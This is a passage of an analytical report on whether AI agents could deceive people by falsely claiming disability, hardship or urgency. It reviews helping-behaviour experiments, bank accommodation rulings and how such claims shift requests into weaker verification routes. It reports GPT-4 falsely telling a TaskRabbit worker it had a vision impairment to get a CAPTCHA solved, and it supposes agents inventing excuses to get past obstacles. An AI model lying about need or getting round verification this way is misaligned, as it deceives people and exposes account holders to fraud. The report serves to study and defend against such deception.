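# Whether AI agents could deceive people by claiming disability, hardship or urgency

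## What are helping norms and accommodation requests, and how could a false one deceive?

People tend to help someone who says they are disabled, in trouble or short of time. Banks, shops and public offices also change their procedures for customers who cannot follow them, often because the law requires it. Both practices are useful, but someone can exploit them by lying about a need. Software that can write messages and hold phone conversations could tell the same lies to far more people than a single fraudster could reach.

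*DRN-5199685*, a ruling by the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British customers and financial firms, shows how an honest accommodation request can go. Mr H, a Santander customer, has learning difficulties and cannot remember the information needed to answer telephone security questions. He relies instead on Voice ID, software that compares a caller's voice with the bank's record of it. When he called in August 2024, the software rejected him, so an adviser turned to security questions. He answered one but could not answer the next, which required numbers in a sequence, and explained that his condition was the reason. She offered him a different question, another attempt at Voice ID on a new call, or a visit to a branch with identification. He tried one more question, failed, and the call ended soon afterwards.

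The ombudsman, Gareth Jones, sided with the bank. Voice ID had recognised Mr H on 154 of 164 occasions, so calling back would probably have worked, and Jones did not think it reasonable for a bank to grant an adjustment that removes verification. Nothing in the ruling suggests that anyone doubted Mr H's condition. But the adviser had only a voice that software had just rejected, missing answers, and a medical reason for them. An impostor who knew Mr H's name and a little of his history could have made much the same call.

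O'Connor (2026) points out in *The customer authentication gap banks can't afford to ignore* that banks' use of multifactor authentication, which asks customers to prove who they are in more than one way, has made it harder for many disabled people to reach their own accounts.

Mr H made a true claim of need to the adviser. A claim of need is a statement, true or false, that the person asking is disabled, in hardship or pressed for time. A pretext is a false story that someone tells to make a request seem reasonable, so a false claim of need is one kind of pretext. Compliance means doing what someone asks, whether or not one believes their reason. An employee can doubt a customer's story and still comply, because arguing with a person who may really be disabled is unpleasant and may be unlawful. Pretexts are common in phishing, which uses deceptive messages meant to make people click, pay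 or reveal information, and in phone phishing, which does the same by voice.

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal over many steps and can act, for example by browsing or sending messages. Websites try to keep such programs out with CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for software, such as reading distorted letters. Many of these puzzles depend on sight, so a blind person has a good reason to ask someone else to solve one. An AI agent can falsely give the same reason. GPT-4 did this in a test that OpenAI reported in 2023, when it told a worker on the errand site TaskRabbit that it had a vision impairment.

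### Why people and institutions say yes

A helping norm is a shared expectation that people should help those who need it. In the early 1960s, the psychologists Leonard Berkowitz and Louise Daniels studied one such norm, social responsibility, which is the expectation that people should help those who depend on them. *Prosocial Norms as a Positive Youth Development Construct*, a review of how young people acquire such norms, pairs it with reciprocity, the expectation that people should help those who have helped them. Reciprocity requires some history between the two parties, but social responsibility requires only that one appears to depend on the other. This matters for deception because a stranger, including an AI agent, can appeal to social responsibility in a first message.

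Helping norms influence behaviour mainly when something brings them to mind, as a claim of need does very directly, and even then they do not move everyone. *Normative explanations of helping behavior* (1973) used a mailed questionnaire to measure how strongly women felt a personal obligation to donate bone marrow to a stranger, and how far they accepted or denied responsibility for others. Three months later, 132 of the women received an appeal, apparently unrelated to the questionnaire, to join a pool of potential donors. A sense of obligation made a substantial difference to whether women who accepted responsibility volunteered, but none among those who tended to deny it.

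The story itself also affects whether people help. *Personal Norms and the Mediation of Legitimacy Effects on Helping* describes a telephone appeal asking 316 housewives to volunteer for a campaign for higher welfare payments. The researchers varied how legitimate the need sounded, and the more legitimate version drew more volunteers, in line with earlier work. Unlike an honest person, a liar can choose whichever need sounds most deserving, and over the telephone the listener has only the story to judge it by. However, neither experiment tested a false claim of disability, and asking for volunteers is very different from asking for a password.

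An accommodation is a change to a rule or procedure that lets a disabled person take part on equal terms. The UN disability convention, in the text held by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, uses "reasonable accommodation" to mean changes that a particular case requires and that place no "disproportionate or undue burden" on whoever makes them. For example, according to Which?'s *I can't contact Barclays because I'm deaf. Can you help?*, most British banks both offer a video service for customers who sign and accept calls through Relay UK, which turns a customer's typed text into speech. The Equality Act 2010 requires firms to make reasonable adjustments. US federal rules, published on eCFR, forbid businesses to charge disabled customers extra to cover the cost of such measures.

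A helping norm relies on a person's conscience, and that person can say no. An accommodation is closer to an entitlement, and the employee who grants it may feel no sympathy and may just be following the manual. Claims of disability can rely on both helping norms and accommodations. Claims of hardship sometimes can too, when an institution has a procedure for people who are homeless or have lost their papers. Claims of urgency usually rely only on helping norms.

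### Three things a claim of need can do

The simplest effect of a hardship claim is to give people a motive to help. Suppose a message to a neighbourhood group asks whether anyone could pay for a taxi, because the writer has just left hospital and has no money. Some readers will want to pay because of the hospital stay, and would not consider the request without it. *Factors Affecting Behavior Toward People With Disabilities* (Taylor, 1998) tested something close to this. Assistants, either on foot or in a wheelchair, asked shoppers for a small sum of money. Shoppers helped more often when the assistant was in a wheelchair, whether or not the assistant gave a reason for asking. This is evidence about motive, but it is harder to apply to AI because the shoppers could see a wheelchair, whereas the reader of an email has only a written claim.

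A claim of need can also explain away something suspicious. For example, a bank employee might be about to end a call because the caller has a flat, artificial voice and leaves a long gap before each answer. If the caller then mentions using a speech device, that removes a reason to hang up without making the employee any more generous.

The explanation is hard to dismiss because it is often true. The Les Turner ALS Foundation's *Communication Guide* (2025) advises people with ALS, a disease that gradually takes away speech, to record their voices early so that a device can later speak in a synthetic version of them. For those whose speech has already changed, it suggests generating a voice from an old voicemail or home video. Pauses can also have innocent causes. STAMMA's *2025 Report on Phone Accessibility* (2025), a survey by the British Stammering Association of 356 people who stammer,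 found that 94% of those who answered the question always or sometimes have trouble with words they must say to identify themselves, such as their own name. STAMMA has also come across banks that mistook stammering for nervousness or even lying. A hesitation before giving a date of birth could come from an honest person who stammers, an impostor searching through notes, or a slow computer.

The voicemail advice is hard to reconcile with British banks' reliance on voice checks. In early 2026, the Financial Ombudsman Service ruled in *DRN-5929733* on the case of a customer of the bank first direct who had failed its voice check. The ombudsman, Susan Webb, defended the check partly on the ground that nobody can guess or imitate a voice as they might a password. If a patient's family can rebuild a voice from a home video, a fraudster with a recording can presumably try the same. The ruling doesn't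 give the technical detail needed to tell whether the result would get past a particular bank's software.

The third effect is to move a request into a procedure with different checks. Suppose a caller tells a bank that they can't complete its telephone security step because they are deaf. The bank switches the conversation to text chat, where an employee asks for a postcode and a date of birth. This can happen even if the employee feels no sympathy and isn't fooled by any oddity, because the claim triggers the bank's rule for deaf customers.

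An alternative procedure can be as strong as the usual one. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US standards institute, cover how organisations establish who people are when they enrol for an online service. For applicants who cannot complete the usual process, NIST recommends a "trusted referee", a trained person who can look at other evidence and make a risk-based decision. Its examples of people who may need one include disabled and older people, people experiencing homelessness, and victims of natural disasters. The referee meets the applicant on site or over a secure video link and records the reasons for the decision. NIST also requires that the routes offer comparable assurance overall. An AI agent that persuaded an organisation to replace an automated form with a face-to-face appointment would have made its own task harder. Santander's offer of a branch visit works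 the same way. The chat in the invented example makes the agent's task easier, because it replaces the voice check with facts that a stranger could look up.

Even a good referee will have trouble judging the story itself. NIST wants referees to learn the signs that someone is manipulating them or acting under pressure, which it says include distress and confusion. But a person who has just lost their home and all their documents will quite likely show both.

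One claim can have several of these effects at once. The Australian Human Rights Commission (2018) recorded a complaint from a man with a hearing impairment who called his bank through the National Relay Service. He alleged that the bank refused to discuss his accounts on one call, and on another asked him exhaustive security questions and questions about his disability. The bank cited its measures against third-party fraud. By using the relay service, the man was both explaining why he wasn't making an ordinary voice call and asking the bank to accept a different channel. An AI agent that calls a bank and says it is speaking for a disabled customer would be making much the same request.

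The effects are worth separating because evidence about one, and remedies for it, seldom apply to another. Taylor's study of shoppers is weak evidence about whether a bank will open a second channel. Training employees to resist a sad story does not fix a form that sends every caller who ticks a box to an easier set of questions. A better lie detector would not help when an employee grants the request without considering the story.

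### What would have to be true

AI agents could deceive people in this way at scale only if claims of need make people more likely to comply, AI systems make such claims, people respond to them when they come from an AI, and existing safeguards miss them.

Testing the first condition requires comparing how people respond to the same request with and without the claim. If strangers would have paid for the taxi anyway, mentioning the hospital made no difference. When a claim works by changing the procedure, researchers need to measure how readily staff allow the alternative procedure on the caller's word, which experiments on kindness cannot show.

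AI systems might come to make false claims in two ways. A criminal may instruct an agent to make them, and much then depends on whether the model refuses. Or an agent with a harmless task may meet an obstacle, such as a CAPTCHA, and invent an excuse to get round it, without anyone intending harm. Either way, the number of attempts matters. According to an analysis by Reality Defender, reported in *The agentic caller always rings at scale* (McConvey, 2026), AI callers can mimic legitimate customers and use up a call centre's capacity. Reality Defender sells tools for detecting AI-generated media, so it has an interest in the threat. As a hypothetical example, if one false claim in a thousand succeeds, a fraudster who makes 30 calls a day waits about a month for a success, while software that makes 30,000 calls a day with the same story succeeds about 30 times a day.

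How people respond depends on whether they think the agent is human. Someone who does will presumably react as they would to a person, so decades of research on helping are relevant. Someone who knows it is an AI will not believe that it is blind or late for an operation, but may well believe that it is acting for a person who is. That could easily be true. In STAMMA's survey, 15% of respondents said that telephoning a business was impossible for them or something they would never do. These people have a good reason to let software make the call.

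The condition about safeguards is the hardest to judge from a single case. The surest protection is an independent check, which confirms a request through a channel or record that the requester does not control, such as a branch employee looking at a passport. Many organisations rely on weaker signals. STAMMA warns that fraud systems which flag hesitant speech risk accusing people who stammer of deception, and it estimates that adults who stammer make about 43 million calls a year to and between British businesses. Santander's questions in August 2024 would have stopped an impostor, but they also led to what amounts to a wrongful refusal, which means turning away someone whose claim of need is true.

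## Do claims of disability or hardship make people more likely to help?

Strangers often help a visibly disabled person more readily than they help someone else who makes the same request, but the difference depends on the favour. The evidence on hardship is more mixed, and looking poor can make people less likely to help. Hardly any of the experiments tested a claim made only in words, which is usually all an AI agent can offer.

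### Experiments with visible disabilities

In *Stigma and Compliance* (1970), the psychologists Anthony Doob and Barbara Ecker reported how 121 housewives responded to a stranger with or without an eyepatch. The stranger asked some of the women to fill in a questionnaire and post it back, and asked others for an interview. More women complied with the questionnaire request when the stranger wore the eyepatch, but it made no clear difference for the interview.

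Mixed feelings may explain the pattern. *The Mediating Effects of Justification on the Relationship Between Prior and Subsequent Helping* (Farber, 1980) reviews evidence that non-disabled people tend to feel both sympathy for disabled people and a wish to avoid them. In experiments by Robert Kleck and his colleagues in the 1960s, people who talked with someone in a wheelchair formed a kinder first impression of him and shifted their stated opinions towards the ones they assumed he held, but they also ended the conversation sooner. If that is how people react, a questionnaire lets them act on their sympathy without spending time with the person, unlike an interview.

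The interview result is weak evidence that the eyepatch had no effect, though. If Doob and Ecker divided the women evenly, each of the four groups had about 30 members, so a gap of 20 percentage points could easily go unnoticed.

In the experiment with shoppers described earlier, people favoured the assistants in wheelchairs even when those assistants gave no reason for asking for money. Taylor had not expected this. If people have mixed feelings, an unexplained request ought to bring out the negative ones, because it can seem rude. In a second experiment, the assistants asked for nothing, but their presence in wheelchairs reduced the number of drivers who wrongly parked in spaces reserved for disabled people. Drivers who left the spaces free were not doing anybody a personal favour, so sympathy may be only part of the explanation. Seeing the wheelchairs may have reminded them of the rule,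 or made them embarrassed to break it in front of the people it protects.

*The Effects of Effort on Helping the Physically Disabled* (Stephens, Cooper and Kinney, 1985) describes an experiment in which two assistants asked people to help search for a lost object. One assistant was disabled and could not search without help, and the other was not disabled. People helped both about equally when the search took little effort, but gave the disabled assistant significantly more help when it took a lot. Some of this gap could come from differences in the two assistants' manner or looks, but those would not easily explain why it appeared only when the search was hard.

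The two results fit together if what matters is whether the disability explains the request. Someone who cannot search a floor needs another person to do it, but an eyepatch does not explain why a researcher needs an interview. Farber also describes an experiment by Samerotte and Harris (1976) in which a man dropped some envelopes. People picked up fewer of them when he had a long scar on his face than when he had a bandaged forearm or looked ordinary. A facial scar makes it no harder to pick up envelopes, so it gave people a reason to keep away but no extra reason to help. This explanation is only a reading of a few small studies, none of which set out to test it. If it is right, a claim of blindness should work unusually well for an AI agent that wants someone to read a distorted image, because blindness would stop a person from doing that task alone.

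Farber's review also describes a pilot study with a written request, run by Irwin Katz, who supervised the dissertation. Some participants did a dull ten-minute task as a favour to a man who was either in a wheelchair or not. Others did the same task in a paid experiment. Later, someone else gave both groups a note from the man, asking them to volunteer between half an hour and two hours for his research. Those who had done him a favour offered much more time to the man in the wheelchair than to the non-disabled man. Those who had been paid offered slightly more to the non-disabled man.

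Farber's own experiment followed a similar plan and found that the requester's disability had no overall effect on how much further help people offered. In an extra condition, participants tended to offer the disabled requester more help after Farber reminded them that they had done a boring favour. An AI agent that writes to a stranger has no earlier favour to build on, so its position resembles that of the man in the wheelchair, who had no advantage among people who had not yet helped him.

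### Whether people blame the person in need

In the best-known experiment on this question, Irving Piliavin, Judith Rodin and Jane Piliavin had an actor collapse in a moving New York subway carriage shortly after it left a station (*Good Samaritanism*, 1969). In some trials he carried a cane, and in others he smelled of alcohol and held a bottle in a paper bag. Passengers helped him in 62 of 65 trials (95%) when he had the cane and in 19 of 38 (50%) when he seemed drunk.

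The contrast is large, but it doesn't isolate the effect of disability. There were no trials in which a sober man without a cane collapsed, and passengers might have helped him as often as they helped the man with the cane. A drunk stranger can also be frightening or unpleasant to touch, so fear and disgust may have discouraged people from helping as much as blame did. The man also didn't ask for anything. Passengers saw him fall and couldn't leave the train until the next stop, whereas someone who receives a message can close it.

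The psychologist Bernard Weiner argued that people's willingness to help depends on whether they think the person in need could have controlled the cause of the problem. In his account, if people think the cause was outside the person's control, they feel sympathy, which makes them more willing to help. If they think the person brought it about, they feel angry, which makes them less willing. For example, people may feel more sympathy for someone with a cane than for someone with a bottle of liquor, because they are likely to see disability as bad luck and drinking as a choice.

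This account has a great deal of support. In a meta-analysis, Rudolph, Roesch and colleagues (2004) statistically pooled the results of 64 investigations of helping and aggression, with more than 12,000 participants. Judgements of responsibility shaped anger and sympathy, and those emotions influenced whether people helped or behaved aggressively. The pattern was much the same across cultures and types of participant. Weiner was one of the four authors, so the meta-analysis was not independent. Reisenzein (2014) writes that 39 studies with nearly 8,000 participants mostly supported the part of the theory that concerns helping. That figure also comes from Rudolph and colleagues, so it does not add independent support.

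Like *Stigma and Compliance* and the subway study, *Attributional style moderates the impact of causal controllability information on helping behavior* examined what people did. This later test of Weiner's idea observed helping in a natural setting and varied whether the person in need had been negligent. People helped more when the person had not been negligent. How much they helped also depended on whether they tended to see misfortune as bad luck or as the victim's doing. The same claim of need will therefore move some recipients and irritate others, however well the sender words it.

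Weiner's account suggests that claiming a disability gets help more reliably than claiming hardship or urgency, because most people will assume that a blind person did not choose to be blind. Someone who cannot pay the rent may have lost a job or gambled the money away, and a stranger who hears only about the rent has to guess which. Someone who is short of time may have started late. But the theory describes what people feel once they accept that the need is real. A listener who suspects that the story is invented has no reason for sympathy and some reason for anger, and public suspicion of disabled people means that honest claimants meet that reaction too.

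### When signs of hardship reduce help

Hardship often shows in a person's clothes or speech, and those signs can make others less generous. *The influence of signs of social class on compassionate responses to people* (Callaghan, Delgadillo and Kraus, 2022) describes a study on six busy streets in New York and Chicago. Callaghan stood on each street with a paper cup and a cardboard sign about the number of homeless people in the city, and occasionally told passers-by that he was collecting money to help the homeless. He wore jeans and a T-shirt on some days and a business suit and tie on others. Research assistants counted 4,536 passers-by.

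He collected $54.11 in three and a half hours in the suit and $21.15 in four hours in the T-shirt. The difference is large but rests on few gifts. When he wore the suit, only 25 of the 1,996 people who passed him gave anything, compared with 18 of 2,540 when he wore the T-shirt. Four gifts totaling $30, all made when he wore the suit, account for almost the whole gap between the totals. Without them, the average gift was about $1.15 in the suit and $1.18 in the T-shirt.

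The statistics are also weaker than they look. The main test counted each dollar as a separate observation, although a person who gives a ten-dollar note makes only one decision. The result therefore depends on the unit of currency, and counting the same sums in cents would have made the test statistic a hundred times as large. A further analysis that accounted for location gave similar results, but the researchers had to estimate the size of most individual gifts. When they compared the number of donors, or the ranking of the gifts, the differences narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The experiment is decent evidence that wearing a suit did not reduce donations, but weaker evidence that it more than doubles the amount people give.

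It is also unclear who the donors thought the money was for. Callaghan never said it was for himself, because the study's ethics rules did not allow him to lie. Callaghan and colleagues acknowledge that many passers-by may have taken him for a homeless person when he wore a T-shirt and for a charity collector when he wore a suit. In a follow-up with 504 people who saw pictures of him, the suit made him seem more competent, more trustworthy and more like themselves. People may have given more when he wore the suit because they trusted him to pass the money on, not because they felt sorrier for him.

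Callaghan and colleagues also review some earlier studies that are closer to an AI agent's situation. In a 1993 experiment by Goodman and Gareis, a stranger who had apparently dialled a wrong number asked whoever answered to make a phone call for them. People were less likely to help a caller who claimed to be a petrol station attendant than one who claimed to be a lawyer or gave no occupation. A few spoken words about status were enough to affect how people responded to a caller they could not see. The opposite happened on Kiva, a website where people lend money to small businesses in poorer countries. Borrowers photographed in proud, expansive postures received less. Callaghan and colleagues suggest that people online have time to reason about who needs help most, while people on a street react quickly.

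An honest person in hardship can't easily choose which of these signals to send. Someone who has slept outside for a week may look and sound like it. An AI agent could describe severe hardship in fluent, courteous, professional prose, and so appear both needy and trustworthy. No experiment described here tested that combination in writing, and it could equally make readers suspicious.

### Whether a personal story adds anything

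Many people assume that a detailed story about one person moves strangers more than a general appeal. Psychologists call this the identifiable-victim effect. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) argued that people decide whether to help intuitively, based on their immediate feelings. An identifiable victim is more likely to arouse sympathy, and so attracts more money than statistics describing the same need.

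The effect has not replicated well. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the 2007 study, a failed one by Maier and colleagues. They estimated the effect as zero to three decimal places, and the upper end of their confidence interval corresponded to about 0.3% of the variation in giving. UK Fundraising's *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* reports on a wider review of research on giving, in which the effect also failed to replicate in field experiments and in a registered report, a study whose plan a journal reviews before the researchers collect data.

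Maier and colleagues also reanalysed earlier experiments and estimated an average effect close to zero. Their method averages over several statistical models, including one that assumes no effect. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* objects that this method can pull the estimate of a real effect towards zero, so a tiny estimate does not prove there is no effect. That is a fair warning about the reanalysis, but it does not explain why the new experiment and the field tests also found no effect.

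The failed replications provide little evidence about whether deceptive claims of need work. The original studies compared one named victim with statistics about many. An AI agent that says it is blind, or is acting for a blind person, is already talking about an individual, so the relevant comparison is with the same request without the claim of blindness. The failed replications do give a reason to doubt that adding a name, a photograph and a touching biography would make the claim much more effective. This weakens a common fear that AI will succeed by inventing richer stories than a human fraudster has time to write.

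UK Fundraising also reports that donors who care more about helping others are more generous, but that reminding donors of those values does not raise what they give. This seems to conflict with the idea that a claim of need works by bringing a norm to mind. Taylor's parking experiment may differ because the drivers could see the people they would be wronging, whereas a general appeal to conscience involves no visible victim. The review also warns that meta-analyses of published studies tend to overstate effects, since replications usually find weaker ones. The warning is about research on giving, but it is also a reason for caution about older research on helping, including the evidence for Weiner's account.

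### How far this applies to AI agents

Several of these experiments used deception. The man with the cane was acting, and the eyepatch was a prop. People still helped, which shows that a false sign of disability can lead people to help, at least when it is visible.

Faking a disability in public takes some effort and nerve, so a wheelchair or cane is at least modest evidence of real need. Anyone can type that they are blind, so a sensible reader may give a written claim less weight. But writing also removes the awkwardness of meeting in person, which seems to be why Doob and Ecker's housewives were no more willing to be interviewed. None of the experiments shows which difference matters more. The telephone studies come closest, because the callers had only words to rely on. The appeal for higher welfare payments, described earlier, drew more volunteers when the need sounded more legitimate,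 and the wrong-number callers got less help when they claimed a low-status job. Neither study involved a disability.

The favours were mostly small, such as a questionnaire, some change or a few minutes of searching. Criminals want passwords and money, but the evidence may still be relevant, because a favour can take little effort to grant and still harm somebody else. An employee who skips a security question spends no money and may even save time, while the account's owner bears the risk. To the employee, such a request may feel more like the questionnaire than the interview.

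Unlike the shoppers, an employee also has a respectable reason to say no. Research on race suggests that this could matter a good deal. In *Differences in Helping Whites and Blacks*, Saucier, Miller and Doucet pooled 48 tests of whether people help Black people less than white people, and found almost no difference on average. But discrimination was more likely when people could justify a refusal on grounds unrelated to race, such as the time that helping would take. Nobody seems to have pooled the experiments on disability in this way, and racial prejudice may not work like mixed feelings about disabled people. Still, an employee who feels uneasy about a disabled caller can point to the security policy, so the extra willingness to help that Taylor saw among shoppers might shrink in a call centre.

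The age of the studies also adds doubt. Most of the disability experiments date from 1970 to 1985, and even Taylor's appeared in 1998. Since then, many countries have strengthened disability law, which may have made people more willing to help, but years of online fraud have probably made them more wary of strangers who write to ask for something. A modern experiment would randomly vary whether a written message claims a disability, then ask people whether they believed the claim.

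## Do urgency, a stated reason or a direct request make refusal harder?

Asking someone directly makes it harder for them to refuse, especially face to face. The evidence that claiming to be in a hurry makes refusal harder is weaker, because it rests largely on one small experiment that people often misremember. Much of the pressure to agree depends on live contact, so an AI agent that sends emails loses most of it.

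### The photocopier experiment

In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), two experimenters asked 120 people at a New York university library to let them use the photocopier first. They gave either no reason, an empty one ("because I have to make copies") or an urgent one ("because I'm in a rush"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more. The table shows how many people agreed.

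| Favour | No reason | Empty reason | Urgent reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% (9 of 15) | 93% (14 of 15) | 94% (15 of 16) |
| Large | 24% (6 of 25) | 24% (6 of 25) | 42% (10 of 24) |

For small favours, the empty reason worked as well as the urgent one. Langer and colleagues concluded that people often follow a script of agreeing to a favour when given a reason, without noticing what the reason is. For large favours, the empty reason did not make people more likely to agree. The researchers had predicted this too, because they expected people to start thinking once a request required some effort.

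Popular retellings tend to leave out the large favours. *Would you give way at the photocopier?* (2009), a blog post, reports that people gave way just as readily for the nonsense excuse as for the sensible one, but doesn't mention the size of the favour. The bottom row of the table suggests that a large favour needs a good reason, so an AI agent asking for a password may need more than just any excuse, which a reader of the post might not realise. However, giving way in this experiment inconvenienced the person at the machine, whereas skipping a security question doesn't inconvenience an employee, so it may count as a small favour.

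The figures for small favours are also less reliable than they look. Five people account for the whole difference between an empty reason and no reason, and one of the two experimenters knew the hypothesis. When small and large favours are combined, 38% of people agreed after hearing no reason, 50% after the empty reason and 63% after the urgent one. This is roughly what one would expect if people did weigh the reason, although these differences are also uncertain, with only 40 people in each group.

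The case for urgency depends on the large favours, where 42% agreed when the request was urgent, compared with 24% when it wasn't. The difference was about four people and fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. In fraud, including phishing emails, the main use of urgency may be to leave no time for checking. The experiment couldn't test this because nobody at the photocopier had anything to check.

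Valerie Folkes repeated the experiment with different reasons in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1985). In one study of 82 people, fewer agreed when the experimenter said "I don't want to wait" than "I feel really sick". Two further studies also found that people were less willing to help when the reason was within the requester's control, and neither reproduced the original results. Folkes concluded that people do think about reasons. Langer's team replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which fits their table but is a much weaker claim than the popular lesson.

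Folkes's result also fits Weiner's account, because people can't control feeling sick. It suggests that an AI agent would be more persuasive if it claimed to be ill than if it claimed only to be short of time. But "I don't want to wait" is rude as well as controllable, and people may have objected to the rudeness rather than the controllability.

According to the 2009 blog post, Key and colleagues later repeated the photocopier experiment with 129 students, and those who enjoy thinking hard agreed as often as those who don't. The post doesn't give the rates of agreement, so it doesn't settle the dispute with Folkes. Irrational Labs, a behavioural science consultancy, describes a 2018 trial that sent teenagers daily text messages reminding them to wear an activity monitor. Adding a reason that began with "because" made no reliable difference to how long they wore it. The teenagers were already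 taking part in a study, which is different from a stranger deciding whether to help, but the trial is a reason to doubt that the word "because" itself has much effect in writing.

### What an explicit request adds

In *Helping behavior*, Yakimovich and Saltz (1971) staged an accident in which a workman seemed to be hurt. Of the college students who heard him, 81% helped when he called out for help, compared with 29% when he only groaned. Differences in how much pain the students thought he felt did not explain the gap.

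When the workman calls out, people learn that he wants help, and anyone who then walks past is refusing him. The experiment can't separate these two effects. The man with the cane on the subway got help without asking, so a request probably matters less when the need is obvious and nobody can leave.

A charity collection is a better test of the pressure of being asked, because people already know what a collector wants. Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman (2017), in *Avoiding the Ask*, placed bell-ringing Salvation Army collectors outside a supermarket near Boston on four days in December 2009. In some periods the collectors said nothing and avoided eye contact. In others they tried to catch each shopper's eye, greeted them and said "Please give today." Donations were 69% higher with the spoken request when one main door had a collector and 45% higher when both did, though some of the increase may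 have come from the eye contact and the greeting.

The request also drove people away. When a collector asked at only one main door, nearly a third of the shoppers who would have used that door went another way, but hardly anyone did when the collector was silent. Andreoni and colleagues had overlooked a side door, so they had to infer how many people used it from the drop in traffic at the main doors. They also had only 16 blocks of time to compare. They later counted shoppers with no collectors present and found no ordinary variation in traffic that could explain the drop. A separate replication also found that shoppers avoided the collectors.

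Andreoni and colleagues argue that shoppers avoided the collector because they knew a spoken appeal would stir their empathy, much as someone on a diet avoids chocolate cake. A theory based on social pressure predicts nearly the same behaviour. Under either explanation, some people who give when asked would rather not have met the collector. These shoppers had to walk about 70 feet to avoid being asked, and avoiding an email takes far less effort.

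### Why people find it hard to say no

In *If you need help, just ask* (2008), Francis Flynn and Vanessa Lake (now Vanessa Bohns) found that people underestimated by as much as 50% how likely others were to agree to a direct request for help. They attributed this to the person asking overlooking how uncomfortable it is to refuse. *Ask in Person* (Roghanizad and Bohns, 2016) traces the discomfort partly to feeling bad about letting someone down, and partly to what a refusal might imply about the person asking. A claim of need probably makes the implication worse, because turning down someone who says they are disabled can sound like calling them a liar.

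Sommers and Bohns, in *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent* (2019), tested a far more intrusive request. An experimenter asked 103 students to unlock their phones and hand them over, so that the experimenter could take them out of the room and "check for some things". All but three complied, and fewer than ten asked why. Of the students who only imagined the request, 28% said they would comply. About half of all participants kept sensitive information such as passwords on their phones.

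The experimenter didn't mention hardship or urgency, but the students had come to a university laboratory and presumably trusted the people who worked there. Sommers and Bohns point out that compliance can be just as high elsewhere. Over six months in 2006, police in Los Angeles asked 16,228 motorists for permission to search them or their cars, and only three refused. An AI agent is neither a university researcher nor a police officer, but it could pretend to act for one.

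Telling people that they may refuse doesn't seem to make refusing much easier. In a second experiment, Sommers and Bohns told some students that they had the right to say no and would lose nothing by it. Of these students, 83% still handed over their phones, compared with 90% of those who heard no reminder, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Irrational Labs describes a 2019 field study in which 45% of people agreed to lend a stranger their phone, but 95% agreed when the stranger added "Feel free to say no."

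Other psychologists doubt that people say yes mainly to avoid an awkward refusal. Zhao and Epley, in *Surprisingly Happy to Have Helped*, had visitors to a public garden ask strangers to take their photograph. The visitors expected the strangers to find refusing harder than the strangers reported (6.7 against 4.8 on a ten-point scale). Most visitors, 74%, thought that social pressure would be part of the reason for helping, but only 2% of the helpers agreed. The helpers may have understated the pressure, because they answered just after doing the favour, when most people would rather describe themselves as kind than as pressured. Taking a photograph is also pleasant, so the result may not apply to less pleasant requests, such as handing over an unlocked phone.

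This dispute matters for deception. If people comply because refusing is awkward, they may grant a request even when they doubt the story behind it, and a less personal channel would protect them. If they comply because they want to help, they would have to believe the story, but a written message could convince them.

Expecting refusals makes some people reluctant to ask, but embarrassment does not hold software back. The same expectation may mislead the people who design security procedures. A manager who has never taken a difficult call may assume that staff will turn down an improper request, just as most of the students who only imagined being asked for their phones thought they would refuse.

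### Email, chat, voice and face to face

Roghanizad and Bohns had 45 students each ask ten strangers to complete a questionnaire. About 70% of strangers agreed when asked face to face, but only about 2% did when asked by email. The students had expected about half to agree in either case.

That gap overstates the loss of social pressure, because an unopened email counted as a refusal. A second, fairer experiment took people who had already agreed to fill in a short questionnaire for a dollar and asked them to correct a document without pay. Face to face, 78% agreed, compared with 35% by email. The email figure rests on only 44 of the 210 people contacted, and people who answer such emails may be unusually obliging. Even so, once recipients were paying attention, asking in person was a little over twice as effective, rather than 34 times.

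People who were asked by email found it less awkward to refuse, but they also trusted the requester less and felt less empathy than people who were asked in person. The students who made the requests foresaw that refusing an email would be easier, but not that their emails would seem less trustworthy. An AI agent that emails strangers would face the same distrust, even if nobody guessed that it was an AI.

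A familiar format might recover some of the lost trust. In another part of the 1978 study, Langer and colleagues posted a pointless questionnaire to people in Manhattan, with no letterhead and no explanation of its purpose. Among doctors, 55% returned it when the covering letter had a form they were probably used to, such as a signed request, and 32% did when the form was unusual. Among people chosen from the telephone directory, 20% returned it with the first kind of letter and 37% with the second. Langer and colleagues later suggested that these people were used to different kinds of letters, but they devised this explanation to fit a surprising result, so it is weak evidence. The overall response is more striking, since 28 of the 78 people who received the letter sent back the questionnaire.

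Requests seem to regain some of the persuasiveness they lose over email when they are made by voice. *Ask for help face-to-face, not via phone or email* (Reynolds, 2022) describes later experiments in which Roghanizad and Bohns had people ask their friends to proofread half a page. Asking in person worked best, but audio and video calls both did better than email. *For best results, ask in person instead of over Zoom* (2021), a summary of the same research, reports that video had no clear advantage over audio. If that also holds for strangers, an AI agent with a convincing voice would gain little from adding a convincing artificial face. But people already know their friends' voices, so the benefit of calling may be smaller for strangers, and people may respond differently again to AI voice agents.

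Whether a request is made live may affect refusal more than whether it is spoken. *People are more likely to promise to help you if you ask* (Julian Conrads and Tommaso Reggiani, LSE Business Review, 2016) describes a laboratory experiment in which a research assistant asked students to promise to complete a short online survey within a day. The share who promised was 88% in person, 85% by phone and 78% in a live text chat. By email, it was 67% for students who were in the laboratory and 53% for those at home. Conrads and Reggiani suggest that people answer a live request almost automatically, but have time to think about the effort involved when they can reply later.

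Many of the students then broke their promises. Between 36% and 51% completed the survey, with no reliable difference between the channels. A live conversation may therefore pressure people into agreeing without ensuring that they follow through. Their failure to follow through offers little protection when they can grant the request during the conversation, as a bank employee often can. Moving a deaf customer from the telephone to live chat may leave the employee under nearly as much pressure to say yes.

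## What do phishing experiments and fraud cases show about these pretexts?

Researchers have often tested urgency and authority in phishing emails, with conflicting results, but have hardly ever tested emails whose sender claims to be disabled, ill or poor. Fraud cases show that swindlers use stories of need, but not that these stories made their victims comply.

### What a click measures

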